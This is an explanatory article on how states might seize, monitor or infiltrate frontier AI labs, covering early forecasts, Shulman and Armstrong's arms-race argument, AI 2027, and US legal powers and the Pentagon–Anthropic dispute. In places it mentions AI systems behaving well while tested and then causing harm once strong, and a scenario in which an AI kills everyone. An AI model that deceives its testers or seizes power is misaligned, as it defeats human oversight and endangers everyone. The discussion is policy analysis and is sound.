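# Military seizure, monitoring and infiltration of AI development projects

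## What the risk is and how people came to worry about it

A state can use military seizure, monitoring or infiltration to gain control of, or inside knowledge about, an artificial intelligence (AI) project that someone else runs. People who worry about this mostly imagine a government or its armed forces stepping in when a project is close to building a system capable of settling who holds power in the world, before anyone knows whether the system is safe. The worry predates most of the companies that now lead the field.

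These projects belong to frontier labs, the companies or institutes that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training is a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the final weights can run the model on suitable computers without knowing how the lab produced it.

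Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. It is part of AI safety, the wider work of preventing serious harm from AI, which also includes testing systems and being able to stop them. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do the next round faster, and years of progress shrink to months or less.

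### Seizure, monitoring and infiltration

Seizure means that a state takes the power to direct an AI project, through ownership, legal order or force. For example, a president might sign an order that puts a defence official in charge of a lab's next training run. The lab's managers would know that the state was now in control, and the public would probably soon know too. A court or a later president could revoke the order, but neither could reverse what the official had already done with the model.

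Monitoring means that a state observes a project over time, openly or secretly, without the power to direct it. Suppose the same official only has a desk at the lab, reads the test results and reports home. The company still makes the decisions and knows the official is there, though it may not know about an intelligence service that reads its traffic. The state can withdraw its observer at any time, but it keeps what it has learned and may later seize the project because of it.

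Infiltration is secret access to a project through its staff, suppliers or computers, in order to steal from it, influence it or damage it. The standard example is Soviet intelligence's infiltration of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong note how much the first Soviet test in 1949 owed to that espionage. Moscow decided to infiltrate the project without its leaders' knowledge. Once they found out, they could arrest spies but could not take the knowledge back. The boundary between infiltration and secret monitoring is blurry, since a planted employee who only watches looks much like one who is waiting to copy an AI model's weights.

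### Why the timing matters

The critical moment is the period when control of the leading project could settle who holds power, or whether AI stays under control. An order putting a defence official in charge would have quite different effects depending on when it came.

Several years before the critical moment, the lab's models are valuable products, and rivals have similar ones. Researchers who dislike the new management can resign and work elsewhere, and there is time to discover and correct the official's bad decisions. During the critical moment, much of this protection is gone. Perhaps a few dozen people understand the system well enough to test it, and the official decides how much of the lab's lead to use for testing. Theft is also most dangerous then, because a thief with the weights starts nearly level with the lab and may have none of its caution.

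After the critical moment, the order may have little effect. Anyone who controls a superintelligence may be strong enough to ignore the order. Shulman and Armstrong make the same point about treaties, arguing that a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any sanctions that followed. If nobody controls the superintelligence, there is nothing left to seize. No clear sign marks the critical moment, so a state that means to step in at the right time has to guess, and can easily be years early or a few weeks late.

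### Mailing lists and small groups, 2000 to 2003

The first people to discuss these questions at length did so on mailing lists, mainly the Extropians list and SL4, and some of them hoped to build safe AI themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed humans. He aimed to build it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnology weapons arrived. The plan first relied on volunteers writing open-source code, but changed to a private research team after Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The effort was still tiny in 2004, when the institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, asked donors for up to $10,000 in matching pledges to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

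In that plan, the government is a regulator that might ban the work. Yudkowsky suggested keeping copies of everything in several countries, so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, the project could go underground, with anonymous contributors sending in encrypted code. The section on opposition does not mention the possibility that a government might want the AI for itself.

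Others on the lists did think about armies, though mostly about what armies would do with their own AI. In September 2000, a contributor to the Extropians list asked what it would mean if militaries, which could spend billions on the work, were already racing to build AI that surpassed humans. On SL4 in March 2001, Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, imagined a machine gun that could tell hostile targets from friendly ones. James Rogers (2001) replied that strength of materials and mechanical speed limited weapons far more than computing power did, and that the most advanced targeting systems then in testing ran on old, slow chips. Yudkowsky's *Military Friendly AI* (2002) came closer to the later worry, remarking that commanders might want a docile tool. A June 2002 message headed *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* was an early call for monitoring, and proposed that somebody track competent AI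 researchers, published research and hardware purchases.

In 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, explicitly raised the possibility of seizure while arguing with the Singularity Institute over whether politics mattered to safe AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas and wealthy organisations to end up with them. Governments might simply seize the research and forbid publication, as Hibbard said they had done with work on cryptography in the 1970s. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, since Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the central idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and it spread around the world. Hibbard also predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations, never on the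 five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks, and this has held up very well. He thought such owners would give their AIs their own values, which for governments meant political and military power. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, worked through the possibilities more systematically in a message to the Extropians list in August 2003. He asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself, whether getting it started would take a huge effort, and how powerful people would believe it to be. Policy depends on the last question, because governments act on what they believe. If policymakers thought that a small group could start a self-improving and very powerful AI, they would treat such groups like people making biological weapons at home: "Expect marines kicking in doors." If they thought it took a huge effort, they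 would ignore amateurs and worry about other countries' Manhattan Projects. Sandberg concluded that anyone who believed a small group could succeed, and trusted themselves to do it well, had a reason to keep quiet and work in secret.

### The 2009 question about theft

In November 2009, readers of LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI, submitted questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. One reader, who had written a blog post about the theft of AI in 2007, asked what the Singularity Institute was doing about that risk. The reader suggested that after a few more breakthroughs, governments and other powerful organisations would notice AI. They could spy on the researchers, take the finished or nearly finished code before anyone had established that it was safe, and launch their copy first, without the care and understanding that safety required.

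Yudkowsky seems never to have answered the question on video. According to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he filmed replies to the top questions on 11 December but skipped some, and none of the thirty replies deals with theft. In two of them, he said he thought commercial developers such as startups and hedge funds were the most likely to build unsafe AI, followed by academics and then the military, and that he expected saving the world to come down to something like nine people in a basement.

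Other readers did respond, mostly with doubt. One said that governments rarely notice a scientific breakthrough just because it is near. The same reader thought they might notice an effort to copy a human brain into a computer, since that would need a huge engineering project after the science was done, but with AI the science was the whole project. Another called fear of stolen ideas a habit of cranks, and someone who worked in computer security replied that foreign governments broke into American companies every day. The strongest objection was that an organisation stealing the code would have to be perceptive enough to see its value and careless enough to run it without safeguards, and such an organisation would surely already have a better-funded project of its own.

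These objections were fair in 2009, but they assumed that AI would stay small. Training a frontier model became a huge engineering project, the kind that the first objector thought would attract attention. Governments also came to see the value of the work, and as far as is publicly known, they had nothing of their own to match it.

### Shulman's 2011 argument

The 2009 question described a danger but did not explain why states would be driven to it. Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Armstrong explained why in April 2011, in a summary of their paper for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*.

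An intelligence explosion would multiply the value of a lead in AI. By contrast, a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with its nuclear missiles. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945 (the United States), 1949 (the Soviet Union), 1952 (Britain), 1960 (France) and 1964 (China), each at least three years after the one before. With gaps like these, or even gaps of a few months, the first country to reach an intelligence explosion could be many generations of technology ahead before the next one began. It might then be able to disarm nuclear rivals safely, which no single new weapon would allow. States that distrusted each other with such power, or wanted it themselves, would therefore have strong incentives to push research forward and to ensure government control over any system that could start an intelligence explosion.

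Shulman and Armstrong thought seizure would make AI less safe. The winner of a race between countries would keep most of the benefits, while an accident would harm everyone, so each competitor would accept more risk than the world as a whole should want. More computing power would speed up progress and make detailed human supervision impossible. A system might behave well while it was weak and being tested, then cause great harm once it was strong. The countries most optimistic about the risk would tend to lead. The Manhattan Project doesn't show whether leaders would have given up the bomb over a serious risk of catastrophe, because its scientists checked informally whether a test could set fire to the atmosphere and found it extremely improbable.

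An agreement between states would help, but it would be hard to police. AI needs skilled people and computers, rather than the rare materials and large specialised equipment that nuclear weapons need, and Shulman and Armstrong thought checking compliance would take extremely intrusive monitoring of both the people and the computers. They also saw danger in a single country winning, since a monopoly on the technology might allow it to make a totalitarian government permanent.

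The argument's weak point is its assumption that the leading project can keep its lead. That requires an intelligence explosion to be fast and discoveries to stay where they are made. The Soviet bomb is evidence against the second condition, because spies helped the Soviet Union build its own within four years of the American one. Shulman and Armstrong knew this and treated it as an open question whether the leader would advance faster than its discoveries leaked. If discoveries leak fast enough, no project pulls far ahead, but every competitor has a strong reason to infiltrate the others.

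### When companies took the lead

A reader who commented on the 2011 summary asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM. Most of this early discussion had not been about companies. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post named after Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013, still put the US defence and intelligence community among the top candidates to create general AI, because it had the money and could hire the talent. The post also quotes a 2010 work by the philosopher David Chalmers, who recalled a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about whether the armed forces or other branches of the US government might try to prevent such AI. The consensus was that they would not, since a foreign power might then build it instead.

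Shulman and Armstrong had written of a government's "in-house" systems, but large companies took the lead in developing AI. Yudkowsky's escape plan then stopped making sense, because nobody can hide a row of data centres or move it quietly to Australia. A state can also put pressure on a company through its registered address, government contracts and investors. A government that fears falling behind can take charge of an existing lab more quickly than it can start a rival.

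Spies can now also try to steal a model's weights, whereas in 2003 they would have had to steal an idea and find people able to use it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, compares protecting the weights to protecting Los Alamos, the secret Manhattan Project town that appeared on no map and to which families travelled under code names. It concludes that keeping weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It links this directly to growing calls for deeper government involvement, so fear of Chinese infiltration has become an argument for US government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast in 2024 that the US government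 would end up running an AGI project.

In December 2026 companies still train the most capable models, and AI systems do a growing share of those companies' research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. No government is publicly known to have taken over a frontier lab outright, but states now act on the labs directly. An export order took two models offline in June. The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought a long court case, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had appealed against a preliminary injunction. It also cites a *WIRED* report that Iran had threatened to strike American AI data centres in the Middle East. Meanwhile, about 1,300 employees from all the major Western labs have signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

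## Whether and when a state would step in

Several writers expect a government to take over the leading AI project before the critical moment or during it. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI becomes decisive for national security.
2. The state notices this while it can still act.
3. The state has the means to take control without ruining what it takes.
4. Acting looks safer to officials than waiting.

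Seizure is likely if all four are true, but all four are needed. If each had an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be only 41 per cent. The combined chance should be higher than multiplying them gives, because each makes the others more likely. Officials will notice a decisive technology more easily, for example, and find it harder to leave alone.

### The forecasts

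Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an early account of how a state might step in in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to think it might be near, the agencies would probably start to monitor the people doing relevant research, and the state could promptly nationalize any project that made enough progress. Bostrom thought it would be fairly easy to track the leading project by watching the best-funded ones, but much harder to prevent all the work, since AI research needed only a personal computer. Developing frontier models now takes far more than that, so monitoring is easier than he expected. In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*,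 Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, quotes the passage at length and criticizes it as politically naive, above all for assuming that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security state.

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Brian Tomasik thought that only a very naive military would leave AI research in private hands permanently. He expected the American armed forces to eventually take over the leading company's project, whether at Google or Goldman Sachs, unless they already had a better one in secret. He allowed three exceptions: AI might improve too fast for anyone to see it coming, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country that protected them. A commenter added that governments might overlook AI until too late, since most were still only beginning to notice the internet. Hiding and moving are no longer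 realistic, but a state could still miss its chance because AI improves too fast or because the state isn't paying attention.

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government AGI project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so researchers would not necessarily become government employees. He expected the labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars.

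The most detailed sequence comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American lab called OpenBrain:

- **Late 2026.** The Defense Department begins contracting OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research.
- **February 2027.** Someone in the administration suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the technology industry argue against it, and he only adds security requirements to the contract. China then steals the weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
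- **May 2027.** Everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers lose their roles.
- **August 2027.** The government wiretaps employees. It also draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct some industrial production, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the American lead shrinks.

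The *AI 2027* summary then describes two endings. In one, the company races on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government pools the leading projects, and a committee of officials and company leaders ends up sharing control of a superintelligence.

### What had happened by December 2026

No project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast is publicly known to exist. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written around mid-year, marked the forecast "Open", and it remains open because its window runs to the end of 2028.

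The US government has moved some way in his direction, though it is still a long way from running a lab. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the country in the lead, ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The force is a four-member team, not a branch of the armed forces. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that it is led by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Super Intelligence Force* (2026) lists technology companies last among the groups whose dealings with the government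 the team will coordinate, after consumers, public-interest groups and infrastructure providers.

Funding is also well short of the forecast. For the 2027 financial year the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requested $58.5 billion for AI and a linked command-and-control programme. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) attributes $46 billion of this to a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and the use of frontier models on the department's own platform. The $46 billion is only a requested amount, and it is less than a twentieth of $1 trillion.

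*AI 2027* predicted that the US government would get involved with AI companies later than it did. The Defense Department gave OpenAI a $200 million contract on 16 June 2025, as the newsletter *Superintelligence* recorded, more than a year before the scenario's first direct contract. In February 2026 the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, eighteen months before the law appears in the scenario, though it wanted to change Anthropic's terms of service and had no plan to move data centres. The scenario also had China beginning to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, but there is little public sign of that. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing separate models around then, which doesn't rule out the early stages of the scenario's merger, since it takes a year and starts with companies only sharing ideas.

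Technical progress, however, has been slower than in the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. If everything since the scenario's publication in April 2025 ran at the updated rate, the administration would first talk of nationalization between spring and November 2027, and the DPA plan would come between November 2027 and August 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected superhuman coders to arrive later than the scenario predicted, partly because governments might intervene. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

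The state got involved earlier than these writers expected, in smaller steps and over a different issue. The first open fight was about what the military could do with models it was already using, whereas the writers had imagined that stolen weights or a frightening new capability would start the conflict.

### A bomb or an input

Aschenbrenner puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons and expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. Electricity is a difficult case for this view because it changed war completely, and every tank factory depends on it, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project to keep it from rivals. Steel and computing have similar histories. A rival who can buy steel and electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers, so a state can leave most of the production chain open and guard only the last few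 steps. If AI is a general input of this kind, an army can buy the same model as everyone else, add its own data and tools, and keep only those additions secret.

The comparison with power stations has two problems. A thief can copy a model's weights, and so skip the most expensive step of making the model, but cannot copy a power station. In that respect the weights are more like enriched uranium. Also, AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into the decisive one that Shulman and Armstrong described, whereas a power station does not help its owner design better ones.

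How much a state gains by securing model weights depends on how quickly others can catch up without stealing them. Aschenbrenner expected freely downloadable models to fall behind. The scorecard marks this "Wrong" because two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were only three to six months behind the best closed models in mid-2026. It concludes that securing the weights delays rivals but does not deny them the technology. A reader objected that the open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent.

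Both could be right at different times. In an ordinary year, a three-month lead would hardly justify taking over a company. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving ten times as fast by June 2027 as they would with human researchers alone, so a lead of three to six months equals two and a half to five years of normal algorithmic progress. The first premise is therefore much stronger if an intelligence explosion happens. Without one, states will probably want AI badly but treat it much as they treat computing, buying a lot of it and running some secret projects of their own.

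### Noticing in time

Aschenbrenner expects the government to notice late and then act suddenly, as it did with Covid. He recalls that in early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

His other example, the atomic bomb, is less reassuring. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939. The resulting committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only about $6,000 for research, and for months it ignored a British report of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. The delay was tolerable because the bomb still needed years of engineering. In *AI 2027*, only seven months separate the first suggestion of nationalization from an AI that is better at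 AI research than any human, so a government as slow as Roosevelt's would not have begun its full effort by then.

The US government has noticed AI, but it might not recognise the critical moment, because the evidence would be inside a lab. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which about 50 officials, 200 OpenBrain employees and several spies know what the company's new model can do. By May in the scenario, the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what that implies, and most other people in government still think superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Officials can use the word "superintelligence", as the White House has, without expecting anyone to build it.

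The first system alarming enough to provoke a state takeover may also arrive when the methods and chips needed to copy it are already widespread. Seizing one lab would then give the state a head start of perhaps a year. If progress is slower, and AI takes over many ordinary jobs well before it can do its own research, governments would have much longer to prepare.

### Control without ownership

Buying or confiscating a frontier lab would be very difficult. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to a company worth more than a trillion dollars that has built much of its long-term strategy around DeepMind's models. A takeover would hurt shareholders and lead to lawsuits, and American officials mostly believe that private competition gave the country its lead in AI.

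These are good reasons to doubt outright nationalization, but they do not show that the state will stay out. They suggest soft nationalization instead, in which a state gradually gains control through contracts, orders, licences and oversight, without owning the company. A government that wants better security and a say over who the customers are can write both into a contract. If that is not enough, it can place an observer in the building, then ask for a seat on the board. It would need full ownership only if all of this failed.

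Informal pressure may be enough to keep a government informed for a long time. Two officials could visit each leading lab and ask, off the record, to follow its progress, mentioning that nobody wants to get Congress involved. Most managers would probably agree, knowing that laws on exporting military technology might apply to them. The officials could then stay informed until their superiors wanted formal control. OpenBrain's managers keep the government informed for much the same reason, since the executive branch is practically the only body that can stop them.

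OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon partly fits this pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that the company announced it shortly after the government had designated its rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation means that the government has found a supplier to endanger national security, and it bars the supplier from certain federal work. OpenAI's managers could therefore see what might happen if they refused. But the agreement gives the Pentagon the use of OpenAI's models while OpenAI still decides how to build them. *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the company keeps full discretion over its safety systems and that its own security-cleared staff stay involved.

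If soft nationalization is the more likely path, the four premises better support a weaker conclusion. There may be no single day when the state takes over. Officials already inside a lab could start giving orders during the critical moment, whereas an outsider would need weeks to learn whom to ask.

### Staff who can leave

A state can seize data centres and weights but not what the researchers know. A commenter on Tomasik's post raised part of this problem early on, guessing that most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 working for the US government.

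*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard, describes how coercion could go wrong. The labs have no fixed recipe for a better model. They depend on a small number of researchers, many of them already rich, who can freely join a rival because California lacks non-compete agreements. In the paper's thought experiment, the government forces a lab to retrain its model to stop refusing certain military requests. The staff comply, but they stop working late and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors become nervous, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and tighter rules, which slow the work further, and ends up controlling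 a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This story is plausible, but no government has tested it on a frontier lab. Its best evidence is that Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and still failed to rejoin the leaders. That shows how hard it is to assemble a good team, but it is weaker evidence that an existing one would break up under pressure. The story also depends on a rival lab being free to hire. If the state made similar demands of every American lab, a researcher who objected would have to go abroad or give up frontier work. Some researchers would also want to stay. Aschenbrenner imagines them getting "the call" and treating it as a duty.

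The stronger answer, which jhallard also gives, is that automated AI research would remove much of the obstacle. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers stops working when a government puts pressure on it. But a lab where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research resembles an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to pressure executives. A state could therefore wait until automation has weakened the employees' bargaining power. *AI 2027* applies the same idea in its scenario for May 2027, when the clearance rules drive people out and the loss is "only somewhat costly".

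OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports "early signs" that AI is speeding up AI development. AI may not replace human researchers entirely. Even in June 2027, with hundreds of thousands of AI copies at work, removing every human from the fictional lab OpenBrain would halve the speed of its research, and jhallard thinks it possible that the last 50 people in a lab will keep a great deal of power. Automated researchers can't resign, but they may refuse to do what they are asked. The model in jhallard's story turns down military requests because its training built the refusals into its weights, and new owners who needed it for their research could face the same refusals.

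### Acting or waiting

Officials will compare the danger of stepping in with the danger of leaving the lab alone. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone will settle the matter. Once officials learn that China has infiltrated the labs, he expects everyone in Washington to have a strong opinion, and few to want a chief executive in sole charge of something like a nuclear arsenal. But officials may think that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", as the president's advisers put it in *AI 2027*. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. A friend of Tomasik's similarly worried that talk of an arms race would lead governments to start one sooner. If they are right, whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on what people say about it.

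The harm a seizure would do to a project matters as much as the fear behind it. In an invented example, a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Officials fear that the rival will steal the weights and wipe out the lead. They believe a seizure would prevent the theft but set the lab back somewhat while people leave and the new managers settle in.

If a state with a lead of *L* does nothing, it can expect to keep *L* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of theft. If it seizes the lab, it keeps *L* − *c*, where *c* is the lead lost through the seizure. Seizure therefore protects more of the lead when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

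| | People do most of the research | AI does most of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before seizure | 6 months | 6 months |
| Progress lost | 4 months | 1 month |
| Lead after seizure | 2 months | 5 months |
| Seizure pays if the chance of theft is above | 67% | 17% |

In the first case, officials would act only if they thought theft was much more likely than not. In the second, a one-in-five chance of theft would be enough. Both thresholds would be higher in practice because a real seizure would not stop every theft. In *AI 2027*, for example, one spy stays in place despite the new clearance rules. Officials who want control for its own sake would act at lower probabilities.

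A state that waits until a takeover would do little damage to a lab's lead may act too late. By the time AI does most of the research and the lab depends less on its staff, the intelligence explosion may already have started, and a spy may already have copied the weights. Aschenbrenner wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, because it will need that long to secure the labs and prepare the officials in charge. But the lab will still depend on its staff then, so a takeover would do the most damage to its lead.

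## How the US government can compel an AI company

An American president would need legal authority to intervene in an AI company. The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to supply it. The government can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of defence work and so puts pressure on any company that wants to keep that work. Presidents have also seized private facilities, usually in wartime. In June 2026, officials used export law to take two AI models offline.

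| Power | Who decides | What the government can demand | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | The president, usually through a department | Delivery before other customers | Reject the order on grounds listed in the regulations, or sue |
| DPA compelled contract or allocation | The president, usually through a department | New work, or control over who gets materials, services and facilities | Comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order |
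| DPA information demand | The president, usually through a department | Reports on training, testing and security | Sue |
| Designation under section 3252 (2010) | The defence secretary | Removal from national security systems | Sue in a federal district court |
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain act | The head of a department | Removal from that department's supply chain | Petition the federal appeals court in Washington |
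| Seizure | The president, if Congress has authorised it | Possession and direction of facilities | Ask a court to stop it, or claim compensation |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) to raise production for the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worked out how the act would apply to an AI company. He found serious arguments on both sides, though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

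The government can issue a priority order, which requires a company to serve it before other customers. A lab that received one would have to process the Pentagon's requests first, using the same model that other customers get. The Pentagon regularly buys goods this way, including software, and its right to do so is well established.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require any capable company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the Covid pandemic. It has otherwise barely used the power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits.

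The act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an order that required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this monitoring an overreach, and the government has since rescinded the order.

The act is unclear on two points about software. The first is whether the government can demand a product that a company does not make. Some federal agencies think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly and did not. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and recently struck down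 most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

It is also unclear what counts as the same product. Steel plate is the same whoever buys it, but an AI model comes with contract terms, monitoring software and refusals trained into its weights. The act gives no guidance on which of these are part of the product.

Data centres are a simpler case because the act names facilities, and because a computer that trains one company's model can train another's. The plan in *AI 2027* to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain would therefore probably be easier to justify legally than an order to change how a model behaves.

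Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. He adds that officials may never need to issue the order, because a company unsure of winning in court may give in to the threat. The act expires unless Congress extends it. The extension in force in February 2026 ran only through September, so any order after that would require another extension.

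### Supply-chain-risk designations

A designation stops government buyers, and some of their contractors, from using a company's products, but it does not order the company to do anything. Two laws allow such designations, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic.

Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 because it feared hostile suppliers could get into military networks. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees, but does not have to warn the company. The exclusion covers sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons. It does not extend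 to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, so that it can come from "any person". It normally entitles the company to 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but a department can act first if it finds an urgent national security need.

Both laws were meant for suppliers such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Kaspersky, the Russian security firm. Kat Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the government had never publicly designated anyone under section 3252. The government's only public use of the 2018 act was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and it covered only intelligence contracts.

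### Seizure in 1917 and 1952

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson had the Navy take over most of the country's radio stations. The Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president, in war or public peril, to close stations or hand them to a government department, with compensation for the owners. The Navy took more than fifty commercial stations, and the government ordered amateurs off the air. After the war, the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. Congress refused, and the Navy returned the stations in 1920.

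This takeover was legally simple because Congress had authorised it five years earlier. It was also simple in practice, because the Navy had its own radio operators and could run a station without the previous staff. By contrast, no armed force is known to have people who could take over a frontier lab's research.

Harry Truman had no such law in April 1952, when a strike threatened to stop steel production during the Korean War. He ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents stayed on and ran the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In 1947 Congress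 had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes, and Truman's position as commander-in-chief did not give him that power.

No statute clearly lets the president put a defence official in charge of a lab's training run, though a few come close. A 1948 draft law, still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, and communications law includes wartime powers over radio and wire facilities. Neither obviously covers model weights or a research team. Congress could pass a law that covers them, and the main remaining obstacle would then be the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. That is more than six times what the Pentagon requested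 for AI and its linked command programme for 2027.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that attack people without a human making the decision.

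In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

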